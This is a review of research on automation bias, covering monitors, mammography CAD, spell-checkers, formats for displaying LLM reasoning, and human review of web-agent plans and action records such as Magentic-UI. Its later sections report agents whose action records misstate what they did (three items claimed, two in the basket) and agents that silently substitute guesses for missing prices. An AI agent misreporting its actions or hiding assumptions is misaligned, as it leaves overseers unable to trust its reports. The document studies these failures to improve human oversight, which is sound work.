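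By these figures, students gained about 0.13 of a correct response on each event the monitor handled correctly and lost about 0.52, four times as much, on each failure. The monitor therefore had to be right about 80% of the time to break even, and it was right 88% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, for two reasons. The scoring favoured students without a monitor on the 12 events where it failed, because any response counted as correct when the monitor was silent, and these students had no wrong instructions to follow. Students with a monitor might also have watched the gauges more closely if it had failed more often.

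### Mammograms that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that might be abnormal, and a person decides what they are. In breast screening, the person reading the mammogram then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

In a British clinical trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with computer-aided detection (CAD) and once without. The software marked about 70% of the cancers. It did not significantly change how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy patients they recalled by mistake.

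The software missed too few cancers in that trial to show how its misses affected readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore assembled a set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, of which the software had correctly marked only 10. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with CAD. These readers found so few cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without CAD.

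| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the software marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers in cases with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers in cases with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy patients recalled by mistake | 10% | 14% |

The differences for the 20 cancers the software missed were statistically significant, but the difference for the 10 it marked was not. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Apart from these six, readers found 33% of the cancers in unmarked cases with CAD and 54% without it.

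For the cases with no marks, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of 0.75 with CAD and 1.08 without, and a criterion c of 1.18 with CAD and 0.64 without. These figures are rough because they pool all the readers, but the criterion changed more than d′. Readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall anyone whose images had no marks, healthy or not, as one would expect if they took the absence of marks as a sign that the person was healthy. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers might have stopped searching too soon, or might have seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

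The readers had good reason to trust an unmarked image. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, the software left all the images unmarked for 6 to 11 healthy patients and only 1 or 2 with cancer. In the new set, it left all the images unmarked for 18 healthy patients and 9 with cancer. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change, and few seem to have noticed it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five said the marks were more useful than before.

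The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Readers with CAD did slightly worse even on the cancers it marked. Correct marks are unlikely to have caused this, which suggests that the two groups differed in some other way, since the researchers could not assign readers at random. Qualifications do not explain the gap, because the group with CAD had more radiologists. If the rates in the table had held in the original trial, readers would have found about 68% of the cancers with CAD and 80% without it. In that trial, they found 76% with it and did about equally well without it.

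Other clinical studies of CAD also disagree. Some found that radiologists detected significantly more cancers with it, others found a negligible effect, and one found that they recalled more healthy patients. The results differ partly because p₁ is well below 100%. Radiologists often see an abnormality and misjudge it, so marking it does not always change their minds.

AI had a clearer benefit in a study of knee scans. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, it raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Automation bias therefore accounted for errors in less than 2% of judgments, compared with an accuracy gain of about 9 points.

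### When the aid gives a wrong answer

More recent aids often suggest a conclusion as well as a location. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

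When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 45%.

The researchers compared correct advice only with wrong advice, so these figures do not show whether the aid would have raised or lowered overall accuracy. With 30% of suggestions wrong, they imply average accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced one. The aid would have helped only radiologists who would have scored below these averages without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

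More experienced readers were also less swayed by false AI marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only three readers in each group, one inexperienced reader who trusted the marks too readily could account for much of the difference.

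Whether a wrong flag does more harm than a missing one seems to depend on the task. In a simulation of industrial process control, people whose aid suddenly gave a wrong diagnosis lost much more accuracy than people whose aid suddenly gave none. But in the mammogram experiment, accuracy fell more on cases with no marks than on cases with marks in the wrong place. This may be because Alberdi and colleagues counted any recall of a patient with cancer as correct, so a reader who recalled her because of a misplaced mark was still credited with a detection.

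### Spell-checkers

Wavy lines under words are probably the most familiar flags, and proofreading a letter is more like reviewing a written plan than reading a scan is. Dennis Galletta, who had worked with Vessey on an earlier test of cognitive fit, asked students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. An early report in the San Mateo Daily Journal describes 33 undergraduates, about half of whom had the spelling and grammar checker on.

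| | Average errors without checker | Average errors with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Students with higher verbal test scores | 5 | 16 |
| Students with lower verbal test scores | 12.3 | 17 |

The full experiment had 65 students and used a letter with five items of each of three kinds: real errors that Word flagged, real errors that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and correct passages that it flagged. The checker helped both stronger and weaker students with the errors it flagged, and the weaker students caught up. Both groups did worse on the correct passages with the checker, because they followed its false flags and introduced mistakes. On the unflagged errors, the stronger students did clearly better than the weaker ones without the checker, but with it they left nearly twice as many uncorrected and lost that advantage.

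The letter had 15 items in the full experiment, so the averages of 16 and 17 in the early report must come from a different way of counting. The pattern is more reliable than the size of the difference. Among radiologists, by contrast, the most experienced were best at resisting wrong suggestions. The students' skill protected them only when they used it, and the checker seems to have led them to use it less.

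The researchers set f at 50% by including as many unflagged errors as flagged ones. In ordinary writing, f could be much higher for misspellings and lower for grammar errors. An earlier test found that Word 2003 flagged only 6 of the 20 most common grammar errors. At that rate (f = 0.3), the reviewers in the worked example would find 48% of errors, compared with 60% without help. For misspellings, Macmillan's *Make spell checkers work for you* cites research for the publisher's writing textbook, which found that spell-checkers had eliminated many once-common misspellings over twenty years. The errors that remain include wrong words, which are not flagged because they are spelled correctly.

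### Highlights and comments on a plan

Software can flag parts of a plan written by a language model in at least two ways. It can highlight words the model assigned a low probability, or it can have a model read the plan and write review comments. The formula applies to both methods, but they would tend to miss different errors.

A highlight based on probability marks text the model was unsure of, which is not always wrong. In the website plan, the model might be unsure whether the shop will close for one hour or two, since many lengths of time are plausible, and the highlight would fall on "an hour". If the model had confidently written that step 3 copies the test database, that step would stay unmarked. A missing step would also have no highlight, because there are no words to mark. For omissions, f is therefore zero, and any drop in the owner's vigilance has no benefit to offset it.

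A written comment can point out something missing, such as "no step copies the customer database before the installation", or an error that involves several steps. But a model that writes comments may share the mistaken assumptions of the model that wrote the plan. If both assume that the hosting company copies the database every night, the comments won't mention the missing step, and the owner might reasonably take a long list of minor comments as a sign that a thorough check found nothing worse. The ticks that AI agents put beside requirements they claim to have met give the same reassurance more directly.

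These effects could be much larger or smaller for plans than for mammograms, gauges and letters. Reading a comment takes more thought than noticing a mark on an image, and an owner who understands a comment may be better able to reject it when it is wrong. But a well-written comment could be more persuasive than a wavy line.

### What reduces automation bias

Many obvious remedies have failed in tests. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flight task with a monitor that failed to report 6 events and gave 6 wrong instructions. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The researchers told a third of the students that they could check the monitor's instructions and another third that they must. They told the remaining third about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

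On average, students missed 1.85 of the 6 unreported events, and none of the remedies significantly changed this. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students given the ordinary training. The "Verify" prompt had no effect, and neither did the general reminder on the chemotherapy checklist. Adding a second person also had no effect, although the partners had arithmetic problems to do and so could not give the gauges their full attention.

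Holding people accountable for their performance has not worked well either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so a reviewer's account of having checked a plan is weak evidence that she did.

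#### Telling people how often the aid fails

The students in Skitka's first experiment knew that the monitor was imperfect, but they still relied on it. On average, they guessed that it reported 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, similarly describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

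In one experiment, people chose among job applicants with the help of an AI system, and those who were told about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this correlation does not show that telling people about the errors improved their choices. According to BrainFacts, showing candidates' ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score also helped, but reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not.

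As with checklist items, a specific warning may help more than a general one. Telling the owner that "this tool often misses steps that should come before an installation" would probably help more than giving only the miss rate.

#### Reviewing before the flags appear

If the flags are hidden until a reviewer has searched the whole plan, they can't cause the reviewer to skip the unmarked parts. Telling reviewers to search first is probably not enough. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, but they had the marks on a printout in front of them the whole time.

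Software could withhold the flags until the reviewer has recorded her own list of errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged each mammogram themselves and then reassessed it with the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. So a reviewer who lists errors first might still become more certain about a flawed plan when no flags appear, without checking it again.

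Withholding flags also takes more time, since the reviewer has to do the whole review unaided. It should help most when the tool flags few of the errors and the reviewer finds many on her own. If the tool flags nearly all of them and she finds few herself, she may do better seeing the flags from the start.

#### Showing what the tool did not check

A tool could state what it has and hasn't checked, such as "Checked: dates, prices, order of steps. Not checked: whether any steps are missing." The idea is that an unmarked step would then no longer look like one the tool had cleared, but there is little direct evidence for this. "Whether any steps are missing" is also as vague as a general checklist item. A more promising version would include the question "Which step copies the customer database?" and a space for the owner's answer.

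## Language model reasoning shown as text, graph or code

A language model can write out the steps that lead to its answer, called a chain of thought, which gives a reviewer more to check than the answer alone. These steps resemble a plan because each can depend on earlier ones and one wrong step can spoil the result. They may not show how the model actually reached its answer, but a reviewer can still check whether they are correct and whether the answer follows from them.

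Companies already choose how much of a model's reasoning people see. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself.

### One calculation in three formats

Suppose the shop owner plans to buy 24 lamps at $30 each, pay $80 for delivery and sell the lamps at $50 each. She asks a program how much profit she would make, and it answers:

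> The lamps cost 24 × $30 = $720. With delivery, the order costs $720 + $80 = $800. Sales bring in 24 × $50 = $1,200. The profit is $1,200 − $720 = $480.

The last step should subtract $800, which leaves $400. A graph of the same steps has a box or label for each value and an arrow for each operation:

```
24 lamps --(x $30)--> lamp cost $720 --(+ $80)--> total cost $800
                           |
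                           +---------------+

v
24 lamps --(x $50)--> sales $1,200 --(subtract)--> profit $480
```

As code, the steps are:

```
lamp_cost  = 24 * 30             # 720
total_cost = lamp_cost + 80      # 800
sales      = 24 * 50             # 1200
profit     = sales - lamp_cost   # 480
```

On the graph, no arrow leaves the total cost, so the owner might ask why the program calculated it. The code contains the same clue, since "total_cost" never appears after the second line, but she has to look for it. In the prose, every calculation is correct, and she has to remember which cost belongs in the last one.

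If the program had left out the delivery charge altogether, the graph would have no unconnected node. None of the formats would show that the supplier now charges $35 a lamp.

### Mathematics solutions with seeded errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to review solutions to school mathematics problems as plain text, interactive text, interactive code or an interactive graph. Each student reviewed ten solutions of four to seven steps, said whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it was not. To keep the steps the same across formats, the researchers had a language model generate all four versions from one tagged copy of each solution.

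| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The three did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives identical statistics for the overall tests of verdicts, faulty steps and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). At least two of the three are presumably copying errors, so the comparisons between pairs are more reliable.

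Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were flawed. A student who rejected everything would have been right 90% of the time, which is better than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine types of error, and thought that adding nine correct solutions would tire them.

This mix rewards any format that makes people quicker to reject. Formats A and B from the earlier worked example (detection rates of 60% and 80%, false-alarm rates of 10% and 30%) differed mainly in readiness to reject, yet which one gives more correct verdicts depends on the mix:

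| Share of plans that are flawed | Correct verdicts, format A | Correct verdicts, format B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 63% | 79% |
| 5 in 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 71% |

Each format had only about 31 students, who saw one sound solution each, so the experiment says very little about false alarms.

The results for the faulty step are stronger evidence. A student who rejected every solution and guessed the step would name the right one only 14% to 25% of the time, so the students must mostly have found real errors. Part of the gap between formats could still come from differences in how readily students reject a solution. A student with a slight doubt about step 3 might approve the solution when reading plain text, but reject it and name step 3 when using the graph.

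The formats did not differ significantly on any of the nine error types, which included wrong calculations, wrong units, contradictions and missing steps. Zhou and colleagues note that the interactive formats did better on most types and infer a general benefit. But each student saw each type only once, so the overall gap between plain text and the graph amounts to about four students per type. The test was too small to show whether a graph helps people notice missing steps, the error type that matters most when reviewing plans.

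### What the interactive formats added

Besides drawing the steps differently from plain text, the three interactive formats put the problem and the solution side by side. They added a short summary of the problem's key values below it, and each value had its own colour wherever it appeared. Interactive text and the graph showed one step at a time, while the code showed all its lines and let students step through them.

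The summary could have helped a lot by letting students compare a number in a step with the same number in the problem. The text table in the drone experiment had a similar advantage.

Interactive text kept the wording of the steps and still beat plain text by 7 points, while the graph beat it by 12. The 5-point difference could come from the graph itself or from chance. The experiment supports giving reviewers this set of aids, but it does not establish that a graph is better than text with the same aids. Testing that would require more students, and ideally a version of the graph without the summary, colour and controls.

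Colour may have drawbacks too. *HoT* (2025), which inspired the colours that Zhou and colleagues used, highlights the facts in the question and answer that a model's reasoning relies on. It reports that people took 47 seconds to judge an answer with highlights and 62 seconds without them. They judged correct answers more accurately with highlights, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was right. This tendency would have lowered the scores of the interactive formats in the mathematics experiment, where almost everything was wrong, so it cannot explain their advantage. It could matter more in ordinary work, where a reviewer approves most plans.

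The students' opinions broadly matched the results. Those who used the graph gave the highest ratings for understanding the solution and identifying errors, although interactive text got the highest rating as a way to study mathematics in future. Each student used only one format, so these ratings do not show which format students would prefer after trying them all.

### Preferred formats and effective ones

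Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, let people compare formats directly. They recruited 50 participants through university classes and gave each one three problems of the same type, which was school mathematics, factual questions that required combining several pieces of information, or puzzles in logic and language. For each problem, participants saw six solutions in random order, one in each format.

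All six formats were text. They differed in how the researchers had prompted the model, GPT-5, to organise its reasoning:

- Answer only: the model answers without being asked to reason first.
- Step by step: the model writes one sequence of steps.
- Majority vote: the model solves the problem five times, and the reader sees the most common answer with a score for how often the attempts agreed.
- Plan first: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
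- Smaller questions: the model splits the problem into questions and answers them in order.
- Template: the model takes a general method for that kind of problem and applies it.

Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. They inserted one error into some of the solutions, gave each participant three problems, and asked them to find the error in one. At the end, participants chose the format that had helped them most overall.

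| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Flawed solutions detected | False alarms on sound solutions | Correct step, among those who named one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3 of 50 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Step by step | 11 of 50 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Majority vote | 0 of 50 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan first | 13 of 50 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
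| Smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Template | 7 of 50 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Five participants saw no difference. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with a plan or smaller questions, but that plain step-by-step text is better for checking. Some parts of that conclusion are much better supported than others.

The evidence on false alarms is weak. The rate was 8% for plain step-by-step text, 19% for the plan and 21% for the smaller questions, but these rates come from only two, five and five false alarms. Fisher's exact test comparing plain text with the other two formats gives p ≈ 0.42 for the plan and p ≈ 0.24 for the smaller questions. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, so some of these false alarms may have come from people who were unsure.

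The figures also do not show that step-by-step text makes people better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of 2.8 for step by step, 2.6 for plan first, 2.2 for smaller questions and 2.9 for answer only, each with a standard error of about 0.5. Detection rates were between 92% and 96% in every format, including answer only, which gave reviewers the least to inspect. Rates were probably high in every format because participants saw six versions of the same problem, some flawed and some sound. If five versions give 260 as the answer and one gives 250, a reader can reject the one with 250 without following its reasoning.

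The gap between formats is larger for locating the wrong step, which comparing answers does not reveal. Participants located the error in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step text and in 12 of 21 with a plan (p ≈ 0.004). A plan may make the location ambiguous, because the same wrong number can appear in both the plan and the calculation. A reader who points to the plan has found the error but might not get credit for it. With smaller questions, participants located the error in 19 of 21 cases, almost as often as with step-by-step text, so the result does not show that structure in general makes errors harder to locate.

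The preference for structure was also modest. Plan first beat step by step by two votes, and smaller questions tied with it. But when Lim and colleagues asked which format made people most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 participants chose plan first, 15 chose smaller questions and 4 chose step by step. This confidence is a poor guide to choosing a format for reviewers, because people with a plan often pointed to the wrong step.

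When participants rated how far they would rely on each solution in a real decision, step-by-step text scored 4.04 out of 5 and the plan 3.88. They also said they were slightly less likely to check the plan, which the researchers treat as a risk. That difference was 0.2 points on a five-point scale, with standard deviations of about 1.4, so it is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Why plain text came last in one study and first in the other

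Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and gave some readers tools for checking them, while Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote and gave every reader the same tools. A summary and colours help reviewers check the text they already have, but a plan or a template adds text that they must also check. Reviewers could therefore do worse with plain text than with the same steps and better tools, but still do better than with a longer, more structured text.

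The "plain text" may also have differed between the studies. Lim and colleagues showed all their solutions as separate steps, which could have made them easier to read than a continuous explanation. They did not test a graph or code, so their results do not contradict the advantage of the interactive graph.

The mix of solutions probably mattered as well, because a format that makes people suspicious would do well when nine solutions in ten are flawed and worse when about half are sound, as in the second experiment. That experiment had too few sound solutions to measure false alarms precisely, so it is unclear how much of the difference the mix explains.

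Reviewers in both studies could judge the answer without relying on the reasoning, because the undergraduates could solve the school mathematics problems themselves and the participants in the later study could compare six answers. An owner reviewing an unfamiliar software update can do neither. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could not check a solution. Showing them the model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct. A clearer format might help such people follow the steps without helping them notice a false one, much as people liked the robot rules more in English but judged them no better.

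### Longer reasoning and a tool for diagnosing it

Reasoning in ordinary use can run to more than a hundred steps. Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag for text of that length. It works in three stages:

1. It splits the reasoning into sentences. A language model labels the role of each, such as planning or calculating, and identifies the earlier sentences on which it depends.
2. It checks factual claims against web searches, and translates inferences into formal logic so that a solver can test whether they follow.
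3. It draws the steps as circles joined by lines, with suspected errors and their effects in red. The original text appears alongside.

In one test, a mathematics student used it on a 97-step calculation. She followed the red lines back from the final answer to a subtraction where the model had written that it was borrowing one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit.

A second participant, examining an answer to a question about the New York Yankees' 1977 season, found that the graph's branch about one candidate, Roy White, stopped without reaching a conclusion. The text confirmed that the model had collected facts about White but never made the comparison. Like the unused total cost in the lamp calculation, the omission left a dead end on the graph. In a long text, a reader could easily forget that the model had considered White.

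These are individual cases, and the other evidence from users is opinion. Sixteen participants tried the tool on two problems and rated it on a seven-point scale, giving it 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Chen and colleagues describe the tool as an improvement on reading plain text alone, but they had no comparison group that read only plain text and did not report how many errors participants found. Participants in the experiment by Lim and colleagues felt confident with a format in which they often picked the wrong step, so these ratings cannot be treated as a detection rate.

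Participants also complained about the number of lines in the graphs. One said that with many lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which", much like the programmers who could not follow the crossing wires in a LabVIEW diagram. The graph's advantage on a seven-step school problem may therefore not extend to reasoning with a hundred steps.

Another problem is that most of the red marks were wrong. In a test on 13 pieces of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, the error detector found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its marks were correct. A simple prompt asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its marks were correct. Chen and colleagues prefer their detector because users only have to check a false mark, but must search the whole text for a missed error.

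In one piece of reasoning with 154 checkable sentences, only 5% of the detector's marks were correct. About 44% of its false marks arose because it misjudged an early step and then marked the steps that depended on it, so a user who sees that the early step is correct can dismiss many of the others at once. A careful user should be able to do this, but the students using a spell-checker followed false flags that they could also have dismissed.

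## Agent plans and action records shown as step lists, flowcharts and requirement lists

Reviewers can check a mathematical solution by redoing each step from the page. Checking the work of an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, is harder because the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's account matches what it did as it searched, clicked and filled in forms.

### What a person sees when an agent works

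Magentic-UI is an experimental web agent from Microsoft Research. Someone types in a task, and the screen then shows:

- a proposed plan, which is a short list of steps
- an action record, which describes each search, click and page visit, grouped under the steps of the plan
- a live view of the browser, and screenshots that the person can open from the record
- a final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it.

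According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, a person can edit the plan before the agent acts, take over the browser during the run, approve or refuse actions that may be irreversible, and check the result afterward.

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent requests approval before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but not before scrolling, which never is. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second language model determines whether to request approval.

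These prompts protect people from harmful actions more than from wrong answers. An agent that reads the wrong page or guesses a price has done nothing irreversible, so no prompt appears. The person has to catch the error in the plan, while watching the agent work, or in the finished run. Few people want to watch, since the point of using an agent is to do something else in the meantime.

### Repairing a plan before it runs

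*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who repaired plans for a team of four agents specialising in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. The software draws the plan as a graph in which each box contains a task and the agent responsible for it, and an arrow means that one task uses the result of another.

The 13 participants worked at an industrial research laboratory, and all used language models at least daily. Each answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball award winners were born. For each question, they received a starting plan that could contain errors, revised it, ran it and submitted an answer. For four questions they had basic tools, which let them edit the graph by hand or write comments and have the model redo the whole plan. For the other four, they could also have the model redo only a selected part of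 the plan, or split and merge boxes in the graph.

| | Basic tools | Basic and advanced tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Essential steps present in the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Average time per question | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

The percentages correspond to 37 and 33 correct answers out of 52, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Both sets of tools used the same graph, so the experiment cannot show whether a graph is better than a list. The researchers did not report how many of the errors in the starting plans people noticed.

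The first two rows together show that many wrong answers came from plans that contained every essential step. With the basic tools, 15 of the 52 answers were wrong, but the plans lost only 5 of 156 possible points for missing steps, so at least 10 of the wrong answers came from such plans. With the advanced tools, at least 9 of the 19 wrong answers did. In those cases the error was presumably in the details of a step or in how an agent carried it out, and a reviewer who only checked that the right steps were there would have missed it.

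Ten of the 13 participants inspected and tidied the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. In both groups, people tended to check intermediate results carefully at first and to accept plausible ones later, when they were tired. The researchers formed this impression from watching sessions of 70 to 171 minutes and did not measure the change.

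A repair also gives the reviewer something new to check. One participant compared having the model redo the whole plan to rolling dice. In a separate test of this worry, He et al. gave a model 1,150 deliberately broken plans with instructions for fixing them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it changed up to about 3% of the steps it should have left alone, depending on the type of repair. When it rewrote only the selected part, the other steps stayed the same by design, but the repaired plans were worse, giving the right answer to arithmetic questions 55% of the time, compared with 84% for whole-plan rewrites. Reviewers would probably do best with whole-plan rewrites and a display that marks every change, a feature one participant asked for.

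### Small errors in a long list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary display to run three tasks at once. They had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 had a wrong result: 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium.

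These figures describe the person and the agent together, so they are not detection rates, and there was no other display for comparison. The individual cases are more informative. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. The person with the wrong pizza order had asked for a pizza and two side dishes. The action record listed three items added to the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket contained two.

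Participants found the record wordy and repetitive. Many looked at the final answer first, and some read further only if something in it seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Reviewing the plan beforehand would not have prevented the aquarium errors. "Look up the ticket prices" is a sound step, but the price depends on the day and on whether the family lives in Washington State. The aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, which the agent consistently left blank. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and for that site the agent consistently assumed the family lived in the state. The agent therefore made opposite assumptions for the same step, apparently because the two websites had different layouts. Only two participants noticed the assumption about residency, one because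 the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

### Why a flowchart can hide a faulty run

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent which of two wholesalers charges less for 24 lamps, including delivery. This is a much shortened action record:

1. Open wholesaler A's website. The lamps cost $720.
2. Open A's delivery page. Delivery costs $80.
3. Open wholesaler B's website. The lamps cost $690.
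4. Open B's delivery page. The page requires a login.
5. Assume that B also charges $80.
6. Compare the totals, which are $800 for A and $770 for B.
7. Answer that B is cheaper.

If B really charges $150 for delivery, A is cheaper and the answer is wrong. A flowchart of the run might look like this:

```
Find lamp  -->  Find delivery  -->  Add them  -->  Compare  -->  B is
prices          charges             up             totals        cheaper
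```

The chart would look the same if the agent had found both delivery charges, because each box names something the agent set out to do and the error is in how it did one of them. The flowchart for returned goods showed a missing case because the fault was in the procedure itself, but here the procedure is fine. A chart with a box for every action would show the guess, but in a real run it would be about as long as the record.

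A requirement list starts from the task instead of the process:

```
Requirements
  [yes]  Lamp prices from both wholesalers
  [yes]  Delivery charge from A
  [ ? ]  Delivery charge from B (the page requires a login)

Assumptions
  -  B charges the same for delivery as A
```

The requirements can be written from the task alone, before the run, so work that the agent skipped appears as an unticked item. In this respect the list resembles the specific checklist items that helped nurses and physicists. Most assumptions cannot be listed in advance because they come to light only during the run.

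### Three summaries of a finished run

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a flowchart, a requirement list and a cited summary (a short paragraph with underlined phrases). Clicking on any of them opened screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full action record was always available. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, saw finished runs and decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given.

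| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirement list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

People who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process seemed reasonable, which fits the account above. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another said that a flowchart would reveal an error only if a step rested on a wrong assumption.

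The figures are weak evidence for ranking the formats. Each format had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so it is unclear whether the requirement list was better or its two wrong answers were easier to spot. The scoring also differed between formats. For wrong answers, the researchers accepted "impossible to confirm" as a correct response on both questions with the cited summary, but on only one of the two with each of the other formats.

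Chance could also explain the difference. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% intervals would be 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the requirement list (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.14).

Participants also took longest with the requirement list. They opened the full record eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary, and part of the list's advantage may have come from this extra reading. Some complained that the list was disconnected from the process.

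Preferences matched the scores slightly better here than in the experiments on reasoning formats, since people liked the requirement list best on average and it had the highest score. But the eight participants who also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking put the original record first because of its detail.

### The combined design, and what 12 participants can establish

For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the ordinary display. Each item had an icon that linked to the relevant screenshot and line of the record. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

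Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the original display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. The researchers reported effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

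| | Original display | Combined design | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The averages in the paper imply that people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a detection rate of 54%. Accuracy rose 4 points only because false alarms fell from two to none.

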